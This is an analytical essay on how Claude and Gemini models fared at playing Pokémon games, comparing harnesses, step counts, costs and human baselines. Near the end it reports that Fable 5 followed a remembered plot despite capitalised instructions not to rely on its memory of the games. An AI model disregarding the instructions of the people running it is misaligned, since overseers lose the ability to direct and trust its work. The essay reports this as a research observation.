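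On the second run, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon. It walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and searched solid walls for exits. It took the short route to a dead end instead of the longer route out. After escaping, it failed to work out that it had to talk to Bill, a Pokémon researcher who lives north of Cerulean City, to continue the story. It kept circling the same buildings, sometimes complaining that the game might be broken, until the run ended at about 35,000 actions.

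On the third run, after 25 hours in Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle and woke up at the Pokémon Center before the entrance. It concluded that it had already got through the cave, and it deleted its notes on the route. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, so it looked for a path there outside the cave. None existed, because the cave splits Route 4 in two and Claude was on the wrong half. Whenever it wandered into the cave and made progress, it deliberately let its team faint so that it would wake up outside and resume the search.

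Engadget called the deliberate fainting one of Claude's more novel solutions, but it took Claude out of the cave at the wrong end. Another viewer, who wrote an essay on this "blackout strategy," saw it as a familiar search problem in which Claude kept taking the step that looked best at the moment and so never tried the longer route through the cave to Cerulean. The harness's critic eventually recognized the loop, which the player had failed to do, and Claude then got through Mt. Moon after 68 or 69 hours.

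The run was at about 215,000 actions when *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* appeared in April, and Claude was in Mt. Moon again. According to *Research Notes*, Claude would get stuck, have its Diglett dig back to the start, and try again, and it had done this more than 100 times.

### 140 hours against 26

Bradshaw estimated Claude's speed from the third run, in which Claude took about 12,000 actions in the first 48 hours, or 250 an hour. At that rate, the 35,000 actions on Anthropic's chart would take 140 hours. The stream's first three days, with 16,884 actions, give a slightly slower rate and a total of about 149 hours, which supports the estimate. At 250 actions an hour, the 78 hours in Mt. Moon amount to nearly 20,000 actions, more than half of the second run.

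According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an average person needs 26 hours to finish the whole game. Claude took more than five times as long to earn three of the eight badges.

Bradshaw thought Claude reasoned well over short stretches, such as a battle, but had a poor memory and weak "executive function," meaning the ability to set goals, rank them and notice when to change them. For example, a friend who watched the stream closely said Claude could train its team or press on through the game, but not both at once, and wouldn't turn back to train when its team was too badly hurt to continue. The friend guessed that a little human guidance once an hour would have got Claude ten times further. This is only a guess, but the critic's success in Mt. Moon makes it more plausible.

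The essay also claimed that random button presses had beaten the game, but Bradshaw withdrew this after commenters pointed out that a random player struggles even to leave the first town. Claude therefore won far more badges than random play would.

Other readers thought the essay overrated human players. The commenter who had got stuck in the first room as a child quoted people who had mistaken the exit from Viridian Forest for a wall, and one who had deleted a saved game because all the Pokémon had fainted. People usually get past such obstacles by asking someone or looking up the answer, which Claude couldn't do. Bradshaw replied that a person who is stuck tries new things and learns from mistakes. The commenter later conceded that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been a fair description, but still suspected that Claude's main weakness was memory, especially for what it had seen. The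 commenter also suspected that Claude's planning might be as good as a person's.

The 26-hour figure comes from HowLongToBeat, a website where players log their completion times. Such people play a lot of games. Bradshaw argued that they were a reasonable comparison because Claude was also committed to finishing and had read a great deal about Pokémon. The figure still leaves out everyone who tried the game and gave up, but the true human average would have to be more than five times higher to match the time Claude needed for three badges.

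*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) provides a better baseline, though for a later game in the series. It reports how long people and models took to play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the defeat of the first gym leader. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one Bradshaw watched, took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, or roughly 5 to 15 times as long. These times support Bradshaw's overall picture without the disputed figure. The same model with the same harness took about three times as long on its slowest run as on its fastest, so a single run can establish little.

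### Gemini's win with more help

On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started a stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. After about 68,000 actions, Gemini was further into the game than Claude was after 215,000. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model.

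Zhang asked viewers not to read this as a win for Gemini over Claude. The stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says the models can't be compared directly because they have different tools and receive different information. Zhang thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

Gemini received detailed text labels for the squares around it and a text map that filled in as it explored. It could also use two other copies of itself, each with its own instructions. One planned routes, usually of up to 50 moves but as many as 150 in extreme cases, and the other solved boulder puzzles. Zhang changed the harness during the run whenever Gemini had trouble. Some of his instructions were very specific, such as a reminder to use Surf when a long route crosses water.

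Zhang then froze the harness and started again on 22 May. This time Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first run. The improvements to the harness probably account for much of the speedup, but he had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harness's effect.

The harness's contribution is clearer from another test, in which Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game. Gemini played about as well without them because it could use text from the game's memory instead. Claude also got some information this way, but it had to remember or write down the layout of a cave, which Gemini could read off the map.

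When Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the same harness, Gemini's lead mostly disappeared. *Research Notes* expresses doubt that Gemini was meaningfully better and suggests that any advantage might come from being able to see one particular tree. Claude was better at suddenly dropping a false belief, whereas OpenAI's o3 once mistook something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, at a cost of about $100. Full playthroughs were too expensive at roughly $30 per 2,000 steps, so these impressions come mainly from the early game.

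Karten and colleagues compared models and harnesses more systematically. With their harness, Google's Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 2 hours 24 minutes to beat the first gym in Emerald, far less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed, so the choice of model clearly matters. But without a harness, the models made essentially no progress, and with general-purpose programming harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code, they lost track of where they were in the game. Progress requires both a model and a harness, and their effects behave more like numbers multiplied together than numbers added, so no fixed percentage of the result can be credited to either.

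Gemini later needed less help from its harness, and it completed the game on Zhang's stream with progressively weaker ones. By about March 2026, it had finished Blue with a harness comparable to Claude's, without the text map, the two specialist helpers or ready-made data on which squares were walkable. It could still write its own programs to plan routes.

### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5

Claude's stream shows progress between models more clearly, because Hershey changed the harness less. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that successive models in 2025 got stuck at the same two obstacles, the Team Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym, led by Erika, and that for months he did nothing substantial to help them past. Newer models reached the point where they got stuck sooner, but Opus 4.5 was the first to get through both.

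| Model | Game | Result | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | All eight badges; stopped at Victory Road | About 230,000 steps by early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Stopped at Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished in May 2026 | About 325 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished in June 2026, from screenshots alone | Just over 50 hours |

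Opus 4.5 spent most of its steps in two buildings. It spent about 50,000 in the Silph Co. offices because the key it needed was lying on the floor, and it was convinced that items on the floor were worthless. It spent another 112,000 in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It couldn't work out which barriers each switch position opened, and it recorded its mistakes as facts.

Yet it crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed nearly 20,000 on its second run and about 17,000 on its third, at Bradshaw's rate. The third run already had editable memory files, and Hershey's later additions, such as support for crossing water, didn't help in that cave, so most of the improvement must have come from the model.

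It is harder to say what explains the final success in Red, because Opus 4.7 had the new visual tools and longer button sequences and was also lucky. Earlier models often had a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that takes the team straight out of a cave, and when they became confused they used it and lost their progress on the puzzles. Opus 4.7 had no Pokémon that could learn Dig, and it later threw away the item that teaches the move. But it also made real advances. It could see the floor switches in Victory Road, and it took good enough notes to solve the same boulder puzzles several times.

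Step counts don't give a fair comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.7 could fit more button presses into each step. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Opus 4.7 also tended to leave a dungeon when it got stuck and come back later, so the milestones of the two runs are hard to compare.

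Comparing runs by hours also has problems, because hours depend on how quickly the model responds. In the competition that Karten and colleagues ran, the winner finished in 40 minutes with 1,608 actions, while the team whose agent used the fewest actions, 649, came fifth by time. Fable 5's 50 hours and Opus 4.7's 325 are not directly comparable either, because the two models played different games.

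The Fable 5 result doesn't depend on such comparisons. Anthropic reported that the model finished FireRed using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or game-state text. One such completion is enough to show that those aids aren't necessary for finishing the game, however many steps the model took. By June 2026, Claude no longer needed the coloured squares, coordinates, text from the game's memory or navigator to finish the game.

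FireRed is a 2004 remake for a newer console with a larger and more colourful screen, so the result doesn't prove that Fable 5 could finish the original Red in the same way. Still, the remake can't be very easy to see, because Anthropic says earlier Claude models struggled with it even with extra tools. "Vision-only" describes what Claude saw, and Claude almost certainly still had some form of memory, since the record of a 50-hour game is far too long for a context window. Anthropic published neither the harness nor the number of attempts.

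### What Claude already knew

According to Hershey, Anthropic hadn't trained Claude to play Pokémon, but its training data included walkthroughs of the game. This knowledge didn't help the early models much. All three models in *Research Notes* knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of Pallet Town, yet they would still mistake an assistant in the laboratory for him and spend hundreds of actions on the mistake. Claude also lost many hours because of a belief about Route 4 that was correct. *Gemini 2.5* suggests that telling Gemini to act like a complete newcomer may have reduced its false claims about the game.

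Fable 5 made much better use of what it knew. In July 2026, the experimenter who had given models a single page of notes tried to reproduce Anthropic's result, with screenshots as Claude's only view of the game. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, and it kept running while Claude thought. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* reports that Claude won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and was on the road towards Mt. Moon when the run reached its 2,000-turn limit. This confirms that Fable 5 can make steady progress from screenshots alone, though only in a single run that covers one of the eight badges.

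The experimenter then read the reasoning logs. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Claude wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It planned to go to Viridian City afterwards, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to the professor. None of this had come up in the game yet, and Claude didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. On Route 3, it recognized an ordinary trainer from his opening line and tried to recall which Pokémon he had. Claude did this despite instructions, in capital letters, not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

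The parcel is strong evidence that Claude was following a remembered plot, even though a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of how it reaches a decision. Claude couldn't have got the parcel's name from the screen. It used the picture to carry out each part of the plot.

The experimenter also ran Fable 5 on Pokémon Crystal, a game it seemed to remember in less detail. In 763 turns, it failed all three attempts to cross the first road, Route 29. It understood the obstacle, a series of ledges that the character can only jump down, and tested the gaps methodically, but never found the way through.

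*The Brave Wanderer* describes a stricter test by the same experimenter, using a fan-made game from January 2026 for which the model had almost certainly read no guides. In 2,000 turns, Claude reached the middle of the first mission. The experimenter estimates that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get that far, compared with two and a half to three hours to match Claude's progress in FireRed. The run cost $113.44, 54% more than the FireRed run, largely because Claude wrote far more reasoning per turn. Claude walked past a Pokémon Center early on and couldn't find it five hours later, when it had to go there for a task. But it learned the menus, and it used a plan from its notes to win a rematch against a trainer who had beaten it.

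The threefold difference is too rough to measure how much prior knowledge helps. As the experimenter acknowledges, the new game opens in a maze much harder than Pallet Town, so some of the slowdown comes from the map. Knowledge of the plot also can't explain much of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.7, because the older model knew roughly what came next but lacked the ability to find a door or abandon a bad idea. Prior knowledge matters more for predicting how Claude would do in a place nobody has written about. To measure that, the experimenter plans to run Fable 5 on FireRed with the map rearranged, so that the game looks the same but the remembered directions are wrong.
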